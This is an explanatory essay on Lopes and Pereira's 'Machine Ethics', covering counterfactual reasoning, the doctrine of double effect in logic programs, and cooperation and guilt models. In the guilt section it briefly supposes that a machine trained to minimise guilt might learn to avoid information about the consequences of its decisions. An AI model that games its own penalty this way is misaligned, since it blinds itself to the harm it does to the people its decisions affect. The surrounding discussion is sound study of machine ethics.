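# António Barata Lopes and Luís Moniz Pereira on counterfactual reasoning as a requirement of moral agency

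## Why do Lopes and Pereira say a moral agent must be able to imagine alternatives?

In *Machine Ethics* (2020), Luís Moniz Pereira and António Barata Lopes argue that an agent cannot be moral unless it can imagine alternatives to what it did or might do, so engineers who want moral machines must build this ability into them. Pereira is a computer scientist at the Universidade Nova de Lisboa, and Lopes teaches philosophy at a secondary school in Almada, near Lisbon. The philosopher Jeffrey White (2020), in *Pereira book review*, traces Pereira's side of the book to pioneering work in the late 1970s on logic programming, which means writing software as logical rules, and to later computer models of social behaviour.

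Lopes and Pereira modelled the book on Plato's dialogues. Lopes was meant to ask the questions and Pereira to answer them, but their roles blurred over three years of conversation. In the preface, they credit Pereira with the technical content and the whole account of artificial intelligence, and take joint responsibility for the questions and the reflections on philosophy and society. This division matters in Chapter 14, which contains the argument about alternatives, because the chapter moves from a philosophical essay on choice to results from models that Pereira built with other researchers.

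Counterfactual reasoning means working out what would have followed if some past event or action had been different. Lopes and Pereira give the example that lightning would not have started such a large forest fire if dry leaves had not covered the ground after a long, hot summer. They also use the term for comparing possible futures. A moral agent is a being whose actions can be judged right or wrong and who can be held responsible for them. Brey (2014) adds the traditional conditions that a moral agent knows right from wrong and chooses its actions freely after considering them.

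The models draw on evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how strategies spread or die out in a population according to how well they perform. They also use social learning, in which individuals change their strategy by copying someone who is doing better. Both suit Lopes and Pereira's view that morality belongs to groups. They think that someone alone on an island has no need of morality, and that moral rules evolved because they helped people to cooperate while keeping free riders under control.

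### The argument of Chapter 14

The chapter is a loose essay, and its reasoning is easier to test when laid out in steps:

1. Morality presupposes a choice between actions. An act counts as moral only if the agent might not have done it.
2. Choosing requires the agent to represent its options and what would follow from each.
3. Looking back on one's conduct, to learn from it or to justify it, requires comparing what one did with what one could have done.
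4. Copying other agents supplies only behaviour that is already on display.
5. A machine with effective moral capacity must therefore be able to construct counterfactuals.

Lopes and Pereira open with the example of utopias. Plato's republic, Augustine's City of God, Thomas More's Utopia and Marx's classless society never existed, yet people have measured real societies against them and acted on the difference. Lopes and Pereira also see danger in this. They recall the dictatorships that killed on a massive scale in the name of equality, and they would rather have many competing utopias than depend on one. Later they discuss Albert Camus's novel *The Stranger*, whose narrator, Meursault, shoots a man on a beach in fierce heat. They think he most likely would not have killed the man if the day had been cooler.

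Neither illustration quite fits the argument. A utopia depicts a future that somebody might try to bring about, so it doesn't contradict any past fact. The question about Meursault is counterfactual, but it is the reader who asks it, and the reader imagines different weather, which Meursault couldn't control. Premise 3 requires an agent that compares its own past act with another act it could have done. Chapter 1 of the book has a better example, in which a person asks what they would have done at some earlier moment had they known what they know now, and uses the answer to advise someone who is now in that earlier position.

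Lopes and Pereira have a practical reason for this requirement, since they want machines that can refuse orders, and an agent that can conceive only of the action ordered cannot begin to refuse. In Chapter 1, they compare a machine that simply executes its instructions to the defendants at Nuremberg who pleaded that they had followed orders. In Chapter 14, they cite Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience as evidence that people, too, seldom refuse orders.

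### Being able to act otherwise, and being able to think of it

Premise 1 is ambiguous. "The agent could have done otherwise" may mean that another action was open to the agent, or that the agent was able to think of another action and its results. Either can be true without the other. A night watchman who decides to stay at his post, unaware that somebody has locked him in, can think of leaving but cannot leave. A sleepwalker beside an open door could walk through it but is unable to consider doing so.

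Chapter 14 does not clearly separate what an agent can do from what it can think. Pereira and Lopes write that there would be no dignity in choosing the only possible option, and they mention the Christian teaching that God allows evil for the sake of freedom. Both points concern what an agent can do, but the ability they then ask for, building scenarios and comparing them, concerns what an agent can think. Chapter 4 is clearer. There they follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in accepting that each moment may have only one physically possible successor, and they call it "relatively irrelevant" whether the agent could have selected another option. They care more about whether the agent can represent itself acting and can generate and analyse possible futures.

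White raises the obvious objection that if everything is determined, there seems to be no room for the freedom that moral agency requires. According to White, Lopes and Pereira reply that free will probably emerges from the interaction of the items that make up a context. This reply is thin, since they suggest where free will might come from without saying what it is. Their remark about representing possible futures is more useful, because an engineer can tell from it what to build.

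An ordinary program in the same state, with the same inputs, does the same thing every time. This determinism is no obstacle to moral agency if a moral agent needs only the ability to think through alternatives. But if moral agency requires an open future, no amount of counterfactual reasoning can make such a program a moral agent, which would undermine the chapter's conclusion.

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, gave the best-known argument against the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that a person is morally responsible for an act only if that person could have done otherwise. Suppose that Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would prefer not to reveal his involvement. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is going to decide against the action, Black will make him decide on it and do it. Black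 could use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's brain; Frankfurt lets readers pick whichever they think would truly remove the alternative. But Jones decides on the action for his own reasons, and Black does nothing.

Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt's explanation is that Black's presence removed the alternative but did not affect what Jones did, since Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons without him. We excuse people who act under coercion because the coercion explains what they did, but Black's presence does not explain what Jones did. Frankfurt therefore proposed the narrower principle that a person escapes responsibility for an act if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise.

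Philosophers still dispute the case. One common reply, set out in *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, is that Black must be watching for an early sign of Jones's decision, perhaps a hesitation or a brain state. Jones could have given that sign or not, so a "flicker of freedom" remains. The flicker seems too slight to justify praise or blame, at least where the sign is something like an involuntary twitch, Frankfurt's own example. Others reject the whole strategy. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* is by a philosopher who believes that responsibility and determinism are compatible but still holds that Frankfurt's stories should not persuade anyone who starts from the commonsense principle.

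If Frankfurt is right, premise 1 is false as a claim about what the agent can do, but it can still be true as a claim about what the agent can think. In Frankfurt's example, Black takes away Jones's power to act differently, and even to decide differently, but Jones still deliberates and can imagine refusing. If Jones could not even conceive of refusing, it would be much less clear that he deserves blame. Lopes and Pereira should therefore drop the talk of dignity and open options and keep to the position of their fourth chapter. They also need the premise to require only the capacity to imagine alternatives, not its constant use, because someone who snatches a child out of traffic deserves credit despite not considering the options first.

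### Foresight, hindsight and imitation

Premises 2 and 3 require different abilities. Premise 2 requires foresight, which the book represents with Prometheus, who thought before he acted, unlike his brother Epimetheus, who acted and then discovered his error. But foresight alone is not counterfactual reasoning in the strict sense. A route planner can compare roads the driver has not yet taken without working out how yesterday's journey would have gone by another road. In Chapter 1, Pereira and Lopes list looking to the future and looking at the past as separate competences. Premise 2 therefore supports only the need for foresight, and the case for counterfactual reasoning in the strict sense depends on premise 3.

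That premise is plausible for an agent that must answer for what it has done. To accept blame for a lie, an agent has to understand that it could have told the truth and that the other person would then have been better off. This kind of hindsight also helps in judging other agents. At the end of Chapter 14, Lopes and Pereira describe a test of intention for acts that had a harmful side effect. The person judging the act imagines that the harm had not occurred and asks whether the agent would still have achieved its purpose. If so, the harm was unnecessary to the plan and the agent need not have intended it; otherwise, the harm was indispensable and may have been intentional. Pereira and his collaborator Ari Saptawijaya have written logic programs that reason in this way.

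The point about imitation is weaker than it looks, because imagination is not the only source of new behaviour. An agent that only copies will never try what nobody has tried, but Lopes and Pereira's fourth chapter describes another way to find something new. Genetic algorithms are programs that encode candidate solutions as strings of symbols, alter some symbols at random, mix the strings together, discard those that perform badly and copy those that do well. Repeated often enough, this process can find solutions that no one foresaw, without imagining any alternatives. However, random variation can discover that an option is bad only by trying it, and if the option is harmful, someone suffers. That seems a better argument for counterfactual reasoning than its advantage over copying.

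Lopes and Pereira still rely on the advantage of counterfactual reasoning over copying. They call counterfactuals "much richer and more fruitful" than social learning and conclude that machines need them. Their evidence is a model by Pereira and Francisco C. Santos of a cooperation game, the Stag Hunt, in which agents that reason counterfactually revise their strategies more efficiently than imitators. Even if the result is sound, it shows that counterfactual reasoning works better than imitation, not that it is indispensable.

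### A moral agent without a mind

Some philosophers would deny that a moral agent must be able to imagine alternatives. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set out a standard that relies much less on mental capacities. They count a system as an agent if it is interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing state), autonomous (it can change state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state). Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer has chosen to describe. Morality is then a threshold defined on those features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it.

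On Floridi and Sanders's account, a hospital program that adjusts its own dosing rules and sometimes poisons patients could be an evil agent, even if it represents no alternatives. They call this "mind-less morality" and say that a moral agent may lack free will, mental states and responsibility. Animals and organisations can also qualify.

The disagreement is partly about what "moral agent" should cover. The definition given earlier combines being open to moral judgement with being answerable, and Floridi and Sanders separate the two. Their criteria are enough for classifying a system's behaviour as acceptable or not, and premise 3 does not apply to that task. Lopes and Pereira want a machine that can refuse an order, which takes more than meeting a threshold visible only to outside observers. But their account of morality as whatever lets a group cooperate is closer to Floridi and Sanders's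 position than they acknowledge, since agents can cooperate by following fixed rules or copying their neighbours. Counterfactual reasoning is required only if morality includes answering for one's choices.

Outside the book, Moruzzi (2022) also supports a demanding standard, arguing in *Climbing the Ladder* that a system must be able to reason counterfactually before anyone can attribute agency to it at all. This claim is stronger than the one in Chapter 14 because it also covers agents that make no moral decisions.

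### What children can judge, and when

If counterfactual reasoning is a precondition of morality, children should not show moral understanding before they can reason counterfactually. Psychologists have studied both abilities, and the order in which they appear does not fit well with the simplest version of the claim.

The most direct study is *Counterfactual choices and moral judgments in children* (Gautam, Owen Hall and colleagues, 2023). Across two experiments, 236 Australian children aged four to nine heard stories about four characters and judged them morally. Two characters had a choice, which led to a good outcome in one case and a bad one in the other. The other two had no choice, and again one outcome was good and the other bad. At four and five, only the actual outcome affected the children's judgements. From six, they also took into account the choices that had been available.

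Gautam and colleagues cite considerable evidence that counterfactual thinking also emerges at about age six. This fits premise 3 well, because to see that someone had a choice, a child has to consider what that person could have done instead. However, only the ages match, and other abilities mature over the same years. The study also concerns how children judge story characters, which is not quite the same as how they govern their own conduct.

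Some form of moral judgement begins earlier. The four-year-olds in the study already made crude moral judgements. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) cite earlier work in which three-year-olds distinguished moral rules from conventions and babies reacted negatively to agents who harmed others. Proft, Waddington and Koymen (2025) indicate that the finding about babies is now in some doubt, but they report that by age five children reliably tell a well-meaning wrongdoer from an ill-meaning one.

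Researchers disagree about the age at which children begin to reason counterfactually, because children can answer some easy questions without doing so. *Basic Conditional Reasoning* contrasts two tasks. In the first, a puppet named Carol walks across a clean floor in dirty shoes, and the experimenter asks what the floor would be like if she had taken them off. About 75% of three-year-olds and 87% of four-year-olds correctly answered that it would be clean, but they could have relied on the general rule that clean feet leave clean floors. In the second, Marie gets soaked by rain on her way to the pool and then jumps in, and children are asked whether she would be wet or dry if it had not rained. To answer correctly, a child must change one fact and hold the rest of the story fixed, so that Marie still jumps in and gets wet. Five-year-olds answered correctly only about 18% of the time, ten-year-olds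 about half the time, and twelve-year-olds 88% of the time.

Bridgers et al. (2020) found evidence to the contrary. When asked to choose between agents who had caught various objects, preschoolers readily considered what would have happened if the agents had not caught them, although children that age usually struggle with counterfactuals. Children may show this ability earlier in social settings.

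These findings count against the view that all moral judgement requires counterfactual reasoning. If only the harder task detects genuine counterfactual reasoning, the case against that view is stronger, because ten-year-olds often fail the task and nobody doubts that they can knowingly do wrong. But judging people by the choices they had, and not just by results, does require some ability to consider what they could have done. This narrower claim may be all Lopes and Pereira need for a theory of answerable agents, though it implies that children acquire moral agency by degrees and that a machine could presumably have it in part.

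### Counterfactuals for good and evil

Counterfactual reasoning is not enough for morality, and Lopes and Pereira do not say that it is. They describe it as a purely instrumental mental activity, available even to agents that always choose selfish strategies: "There exists counter-factuality for the good, and for evil." For example, a swindler who works out which lie gave away a failed fraud and does better next time has reasoned counterfactually with some skill.

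Imagining alternatives can also weaken a sound moral judgement. *Imaginative Thought* describes an experiment in which people judged an action against a Muslim passenger to be wrong, then tried to imagine circumstances that would make it acceptable. Some imagined that the passenger had been rude, so religion was not the reason for the action. Others imagined that the passenger had been threatening, so a duty to protect other people took priority. Participants rarely answered that such an action is never acceptable.

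The argument leaves open the standard by which an agent ranks the alternatives it has imagined. A trading program that compared every past and future deal by its owner's profit, and ignored the effects on everyone else, would satisfy all the premises. Brey expects that even future robots with a capacity for moral deliberation will probably lack important features of human agents. Pereira and Lopes suggest that a working equivalent of guilt could supply part of what is missing. In Chapter 14 itself, they measure a good moral decision by expected utility, the value of each possible result weighted by its probability, though they adopt this measure "with due reservations".

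## How is counterfactual reasoning built into machines, and what does it achieve?

Pereira has built counterfactual reasoning into two different kinds of program. With Ari Saptawijaya, he wrote logic programs that work out whether something would still have happened if an earlier event had been different. With Francisco C. Santos, he modelled a population playing a repeated cooperation game, in which players can revise their strategy by considering what another choice would have earned them. In *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics*, Pereira and Saptawijaya treat the individual and the group as separate realms and hope to connect them. These two models are not connected, because the logic programs contain no population and the population model represents no causes beyond the payoffs of the game.

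### Changing one fact in a logic program

A logic program consists of facts and of rules of the form "A is true if B and C are true". In simple cases, the program treats anything it cannot derive from them as false. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Counterfactuals in Critical Thinking with Application to Morality*, use the example of the forest fire and add a barbecue as a second possible cause. Their program amounts to this:

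- There is a fire if there is a barbecue and there are dry leaves.
- There is a fire if there is no barbecue, but there are lightning and dry leaves.
- There is lightning if there is a storm.
- There are dry leaves.

No rule says when there is a storm or a barbecue, so the program is free to assume either one, or its absence, in order to explain what happened. Suppose that lightning struck and the forest burned. The program then evaluates the statement "if there had been no lightning, there would have been no fire" in three steps:

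1. It looks for background conditions that explain the observations. A storm without a barbecue would explain both the lightning and the fire, and so would a storm with a barbecue. Pereira and Saptawijaya choose the first because it is simpler, and the program holds it fixed from then on.
2. It makes the "if" part true by force. It removes the rule that derives lightning from a storm and adds that there was no lightning.
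3. It checks whether the "then" part follows. With no barbecue and no lightning, neither rule for fire applies, so there is no fire and the counterfactual is true.

If the program had chosen the other explanation in step 1, its answer would have been different, because the barbecue would have burned the forest anyway.

The steps come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, but leave out its probabilities. Step 2 deliberately leaves the storm in place. *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, by Pereira and Saptawijaya, gives a fuller version of the example, in which the storm's wind also blows leaves to the ground. Removing the lightning does not stop the wind, so the leaves still fall.

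This is less than the imagination that Lopes and Pereira ask for in Chapter 14, because a programmer writes the causal rules and somebody supplies the question. As a possible extension, Pereira and Saptawijaya suggest running the method in reverse, so that the program starts from a wrong and searches for the change that would have prevented it. An agent that could do this for its own actions would be much closer to learning from its past.

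### Was the harm a means or a side effect?

Pereira and Saptawijaya apply the method to the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. Under the doctrine, causing harm can be permissible as a side effect of pursuing a good end, but not as a means to it. They use the test from Chapter 14. If the goal would have failed without the harm, the harm was a means and the action is impermissible.

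The trolley problem shows the difference between harm as a side effect and harm as a means. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge case, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Pereira and Saptawijaya do not work through this pair with counterfactuals, but their steps apply easily. In the switch case, the five are safe because the trolley has left their track. If we remove the collision with the one man, they still survive, so his death is a side effect. In the footbridge case, the collision stops the trolley. If we remove the collision, the five die, so the man's death is a means of saving them.

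Pereira and Saptawijaya work through a pair of cases from war. A terror bomber kills civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender, while a tactical bomber destroys a military target and kills the same number of civilians nearby. If the civilians had not died, the terror bombing would not have ended the war, but the tactical bombing still would have. The program therefore forbids terror bombing and permits tactical bombing, as the doctrine of double effect does.

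These verdicts depend heavily on how the programmer describes the case. In the terror-bombing program, the deaths cause the terror. If the programmer had written instead that bombing a city causes the terror, the enemy would surrender even without the deaths, and the same test would permit the attack. The test also doesn't measure how much good the action does. It would let someone divert a trolley from a parked bicycle onto a man, since the bicycle would have survived whether or not the trolley hit him. The traditional doctrine rules this out by also requiring the good to be in proportion to the harm.

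The test can also misclassify a harm when the outcome has a backup cause. An air force might kill civilians to terrorise the enemy and, on the same night, destroy a fuel depot whose loss would have ended the war anyway. The war would still have ended without the civilian deaths, so the test classes them as a side effect, although the air force intended them as a means. Chapter 14 allows for this by saying only that an unnecessary harm *need not* have been intended. Pereira and Santos (2019), in *Counterfactual thinking in cooperation dynamics*, summarise the same test less cautiously, saying that such actions were not immoral.

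In *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, Pereira, Han and Lopes (2021) say that a counterfactual test intuitively captures moral responsibility by comparing the world after our actions with the world as it would have been without them. Frankfurt's story of Black and Jones raises a similar problem for this test. Jones seems responsible even though Black would have brought about the same result without Jones's decision.

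Pereira and Saptawijaya also model a case in which many people disagree with the doctrine. In the Loop case, the side track curves back towards the five, and only the body of a heavy man sitting on it will stop the trolley. His death is now a means of saving the five, so the doctrine forbids diverting the trolley, yet 56% of respondents in a survey they cite thought it permissible. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to accommodate such cases. It forbids acting *in order that* a harm will occur, but can allow acting *because* the harm will occur.

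To represent Kamm's distinction, the program evaluates a second counterfactual: if nobody had pushed the man onto the track, would the trolley have missed him? In the Loop case he was already there without being pushed, so the counterfactual is false and the program permits diverting the trolley. In a variant where the bystander also pushes him onto the track, the counterfactual is true and the program forbids the action. The program reproduces Kamm's verdicts but not her reason for them, because it checks for an additional action, while her distinction concerns why the agent acts. It would permit diverting the trolley in the original Loop case even if the bystander did so in order to hit the man.

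A machine can give the right answers in trolley cases without reasoning counterfactually. Pereira and Saptawijaya report that their earlier programs handled both diverting the trolley and pushing a man this way. The programmers listed the possible actions and added a constraint against the consequences of those that the doctrine of double effect forbids, and the program returned the remaining actions. Its answers matched people's judgements in a psychological study. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia tested a different logic-programming framework, with its own model of causality, on the trolley problem and the same doctrine. The counterfactual test has an advantage over Pereira and Saptawijaya's earlier programs, because it derives from the causal rules whether a harm is a means, so nobody has to label it in advance.

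### The Stag Hunt

The population model instead examines whether groups cooperate more when their members reason counterfactually. It builds on the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare without knowing what the other will do. Both do best by hunting stag together, which gives each a payoff of 4, but a hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0. Hunting hare is safer because it gives a payoff of 3 whatever the other hunter does.

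The stag hunt is a coordination game: it has more than one stable outcome, and each player does best by matching the other. The worse outcome, in which both hunt hare, can be hard to leave. Pereira and Santos do not include this calculation, but if a proportion *p* of possible partners hunt stag, hunting stag earns 4*p* on average, which is more than the 3 from hunting hare only if *p* is above three quarters. When two hunters have both chosen hare, each reasons that he would have earned 0 instead of 3 had he alone chosen stag, so he sticks to hare. Their reasoning is correct, but it keeps them both at 3 when they could each have had 4.

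Pereira and Santos obtained their results from a version for larger groups. Each member of a group of *N* contributes either an amount *c* to a common project or nothing. If fewer than *M* members contribute, the project produces nothing and the contributors lose their contributions. Otherwise, the contributions are multiplied by a factor *F* and everyone gets an equal share, including the free riders.

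In their main example, the groups have six members, the threshold is three, the cost is 1 and the factor is 5.5. Their formula then gives a player these payoffs:

| Other members who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for free riding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 3.58 | 3.67 |
| 5 | 4.50 | 4.58 |

A player is better off contributing only when exactly two others contribute, because the player's own contribution then makes the project succeed. If fewer than two others contribute, the player's contribution is wasted, and if more than two do, the project succeeds anyway and the player does slightly better by free riding.

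### Copying others or reconsidering one's own choice

The population has 50 players, who meet in random groups. From time to time a player reconsiders its strategy, and Pereira and Santos compare two rules for doing so:

- **Social learning.** The player picks another player at random and compares their average payoffs. The better the other is doing, the more likely the player is to copy it.
- **Counterfactual thinking.** The player compares its average payoff with what it would have earned by playing the other strategy while everyone else played as before. The more it would have gained, the more likely it is to switch.

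Both rules use the same formula, 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)), to turn the difference in payoff, *d*, into a probability of switching. β determines how reliably players follow the better payoff. Pereira and Santos set it to 5, so players sometimes make mistakes. Players also ignore both rules 1% of the time and adopt a strategy at random.

A population of social learners spent most of its time with few contributors, while a population of counterfactual thinkers spent most of its time in a stable mixture of contributors and free riders. Both populations have a tipping point, below which contributions tend to die out and above which they tend to spread, but it is lower for counterfactual thinkers.

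Pereira and Santos then let players use social learning on some occasions and counterfactual thinking on others. They report that a "tiny prevalence" of counterfactual thinking was enough to make the whole population highly cooperative. They don't say in the text how small the share was or which threshold *M* they used. In Chapter 14, Lopes and Pereira mention a minority of "say twenty percent", but only as part of a research question.

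### What gets cooperation started?

As the example of the two hare hunters showed, accurate counterfactual reasoning can keep players in the worse outcome, so something else must move a population in which nobody contributes. In the equations of Pereira and Santos, counterfactual thinkers can start contributing by mistake. A lone contributor would lose 1, so a counterfactual thinker should not switch, but with β at 5 it switches anyway about 0.7% of the time. Random changes of strategy also add new contributors, among both counterfactual thinkers and social learners. Social learners have no other source of new contributors, because they have no contributor to copy.

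Mistakes still matter when more players contribute. Suppose 12 of the 50 players do. With the same settings, the equations show that a free rider would still lose slightly, on average, by switching. Even so, each free rider who reconsiders has about a 29% chance of starting to contribute, while each contributor who reconsiders has about a 79% chance of stopping. Because there are 38 free riders and only 12 contributors, the number of contributors tends to rise. Among social learners, it would tend to fall.

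Once about 15 players contribute, a free rider's group is often just one contribution short of the threshold, and switching raises the free rider's payoff on average. From that point, sound counterfactual reasoning helps contributions spread. Pereira and Santos explain their result this way, saying that individuals can see what they lose by missing the threshold and react to it. Their explanation is correct but incomplete, because some of the advantage over social learning comes from mistakes that players can make even with no one to copy.

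The comparison is also uneven because social learners need to know only how well somebody else is doing, whereas counterfactual thinkers need to know what they would have earned from a choice they did not make. Pereira and Santos acknowledge that this is "a strong assumption" and say it rules out counterfactual thinking in some settings. Some of the benefit may therefore come from better information rather than better reasoning.

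### From the paper to the book

Lopes and Pereira write in Chapter 14 that experiments "clearly show" the advantage of counterfactual reasoning over copying. But the results come from the group version of the Stag Hunt, and they describe only the two-person version. They also don't mention that the effect depends on the type of game.

Pereira and Santos report a more limited result in the paper. When they set the threshold *M* to 1, so that players no longer needed to coordinate, the two rules gave equivalent results and both populations moved towards free riding. This happened because, with these payoffs and no threshold to reach, a player always does better by not contributing, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and accurate counterfactual reasoning confirms this. Pereira and colleagues, including Lopes, later stated the narrower finding that counterfactual thinking greatly increases cooperation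 in coordination problems and has limited impact elsewhere. They also say that the effect occurs in large populations, though the population in the earlier paper has only 50 members.

Even the narrower finding concerns a very simple kind of counterfactual reasoning. In *From Machine Morals to the Machinery of Morality*, a talk on the book, Pereira (2021) compares the rule to debugging a program and to "best response", a standard idea in game theory in which each player chooses the action that benefits them most given what the others do. Unlike the logic programs, the players don't reason about causes. They also never consider whether they have wronged anyone.

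The players in the model also care only about their own payoffs, and Pereira and Santos call this form of counterfactual thinking "egotistic". They describe, but do not model, a more sophisticated player who would look for an alternative that doesn't leave the other player worse off. Even this player would be acting out of fear of how the other might react.

The model is therefore evidence about coordination, which can serve bad ends. Suppose several companies could profit by fixing prices, but only if enough of them joined in. They would be in a group Stag Hunt, and reasoning like Pereira and Santos's players would make it easier for them to form a cartel. The rule they followed would take no account of the harm to their customers.

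## What is guilt in a machine, and does it help agents cooperate?

The players in the Stag Hunt simulations never checked whether they had wronged anyone. In Chapter 12 of *Machine Ethics*, Lopes and Pereira propose guilt as a way to penalise agents for doing wrong. They think every culture recognises guilt and a computer can simulate it, so it seems to them like a good place to start building moral machines.

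They separate guilt from shame, though they believe both evolved to promote cooperation. Guilt is about something a person did, and a person can feel it when nobody else knows. Shame is about what sort of person one is, and it depends on getting caught and having a reputation to lose. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025) gives the example of a liar, who feels guilt for telling a lie but shame for being a liar. *Guilt for Non-Humans*, by Pereira, Han and colleagues, leaves out shame because it involves reputation.

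Lopes and Pereira base their view of guilt's function on the work of the biologist Robert Trivers and the economist Robert Frank. Trivers speculated that guilt evolved because it makes cheating less attractive. A cheat may gain materially but suffers emotionally, and this leads people to cooperate. Frank noted that the tendency is so strong that people avoid cheating even partners they are unlikely to deal with again. Lopes and Pereira add that the pain of guilt helps prevent further wrongdoing, because people want to avoid feeling it again.

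Lopes and Pereira define guilt in a machine as a kind of self-punishment. An agent that has betrayed a cooperating partner simulates having played differently. If the other move would have been preferable, the agent deducts something from its winnings and changes its behaviour. This is functional guilt, a mechanism that serves the function of guilt whether or not the machine feels anything.

A robot can have a simpler form of functional guilt that doesn't require it to imagine alternatives. In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) describe a design by Arkin and Ulan for battlefield robots. A number representing guilt rises after each wrongful use of lethal force, and once it reaches a set limit, the robot can no longer use such force.

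### "If only I hadn't"

In people, guilt and counterfactual reasoning seem to be linked. *Guilt for Non-Humans* cites a psychology paper by Niedenthal, Tangney and Gavanski whose title pairs shame with "If only I weren't" and guilt with "If only I hadn't". According to *The effect of counterfactual treatment on the consistency between ethnic minority values*, thinking about how one could have achieved a better result may improve later conduct but can also cause self-blame, regret and guilt. According to *Guilt and Shame of What Might Have Been in Optimistic Offender Drivers*, such thoughts about a personal choice, like drinking before driving, bring guilt or shame if the person has failed to meet accepted norms.

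People can also feel this kind of guilt when they have done nothing wrong. *Beyond Self-Blame*, a study of parents whose child had died, describes a mother who wondered for more than two years whether taking her son to a dermatologist had contributed to his death. Another parent kept asking "what if", and realised only in therapy that nothing more could have been done. A machine would make the same mistake if it punished itself whenever another choice would have turned out better, so it also needs a norm that distinguishes wrongdoing from bad luck.

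There is some evidence that guilt makes people more cooperative. Cimpeanu and colleagues cite an experiment by Ketelaar and Au, who found that inducing guilt made previously uncooperative players more cooperative in a repeated game. *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity* (Dolan, 2025) describes a larger study in which people tended to be more generous when they knew how their choices could harm others. The effect appeared to come from guilt rather than worry about other people's opinions. But AlphaGalileo's *Guilt makes us more prosocial* reports that people in the same study often avoided guilt by deliberately ignoring the consequences of their decisions. A machine that learned to minimise its guilt might also learn to avoid information about the consequences of its decisions.

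### The Prisoner's Dilemma with guilt

The standard test for guilt in these models is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners each decide whether to stay silent or confess, without knowing what the other will do. Suppose each serves 6 years if both stay silent and 8 if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner serves 2 years and the silent one serves 10. Each prisoner serves less time by confessing, whatever the other does, but both serve less if they both stay silent than if they both confess.

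Lopes and Pereira do not work through an example in Chapter 12, but this one shows a problem with their definition of guilt. Suppose a prisoner confesses and then learns that the other stayed silent. Staying silent would have raised the confessor's own sentence from 2 years to 6, so a selfish prisoner would not prefer it. A prisoner who cared only about the total of the two sentences would have no preference, because it is 12 years either way. Only a prisoner who gives extra weight to the partner's loss, or who cares about fairness, would prefer to have stayed silent. Counterfactual reasoning can show that the betrayal added 4 years to the partner's sentence, but the programmer still has to make that loss matter to the agent.

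Suppose that the programmer does so, and that betraying a silent partner now carries guilt as bad as 5 years in prison:

| Prisoner's choice | Partner stays silent | Partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 6 | 10 |
| Confess, without guilt | 2 | 8 |
| Confess, with guilt | 7 | 8 |

A prisoner now does best to stay silent if the partner stays silent, but should still confess if the partner confesses. Any guilt worth more than 4 years has this effect, which turns the dilemma into a coordination game like the Stag Hunt. With guilt worth 5 years, a prisoner should stay silent only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Stronger guilt lowers this threshold to one half at 6 years and one fifth at 12, but no amount of guilt makes silence the best reply to a partner who is certain to confess.

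If a prisoner felt guilt equivalent to 5 years in prison after every confession, even when the partner also confessed, silence would be the better choice whatever the partner did. But a partner without guilt could exploit this by confessing and serving 2 years, while the silent prisoner served 10.

### Guilt that depends on the partner

Pereira and colleagues tested both kinds of guilt in a population of 100 agents playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with ten rounds in the main example. An agent earns 1 per round if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Agents change strategy by social learning, with occasional random switches, as in the Stag Hunt model.

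Each agent has a guilt counter and a threshold. The counter goes up by 1 when the agent does something it treats as wrong. At the threshold, the agent can pay a cost, γ, to bring the counter down again. Pereira and colleagues first gave agents either a threshold of zero, so that they felt guilty after every wrong, or an infinite one, so that they never did. This gave five strategies:

- A **guiltless cooperator** always cooperates.
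- A **guiltless defector** always defects.
- A **guilt-prone cooperator** always cooperates, so it never has anything to feel guilty about.
- A **repeat offender** pays the guilt cost but goes on defecting.
- A **reformer** defects at first, pays the guilt cost once and then cooperates.

In the non-social version of the model, guilt follows every defection. In the social version, an agent feels guilty only if its partner cooperated or also showed guilt. A reformer that meets a guiltless defector therefore feels no guilt and continues to defect. With γ set at 1.1, the equations give these average payoffs per round:

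| Agent and partner | Non-social guilt | Social guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Reformer with another reformer | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Reformer with a guiltless defector | −1.01 | 0 |
| Guiltless defector with a reformer | 1.80 | 0 |
| Repeat offender with a reformer | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When guilt is non-social, guiltless defectors exploit reformers and take over the population, however much guilt lowers an agent's payoff. Reformers can spread when guilt is social, because guiltless defectors then gain nothing from them and reformers do well with each other.

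The payoff an agent loses to guilt, γ, also has to fall within a certain range. If γ were 0.5, a repeat offender would earn 1.30 per round from a reformer, more than the 0.85 that two reformers would earn together, so faking remorse would be profitable. In the main example, reformers have the advantage over both kinds of defector when γ is between 1 and 9. The lower limit is what an agent gives up by cooperating, and the upper limit is what it gains from nine rounds of mutual cooperation.

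Reformers are the most common strategy over a much narrower range of γ, from about 1.0 to 1.5. Cimpeanu and colleagues explain why in their later model. When guilt greatly reduces an agent's payoff, guiltless cooperators, who avoid that loss, can displace reformers, and guiltless defectors then exploit the cooperators. When the benefit of cooperation is four times its cost instead of twice, reformers are the most common strategy up to a γ of about 5.

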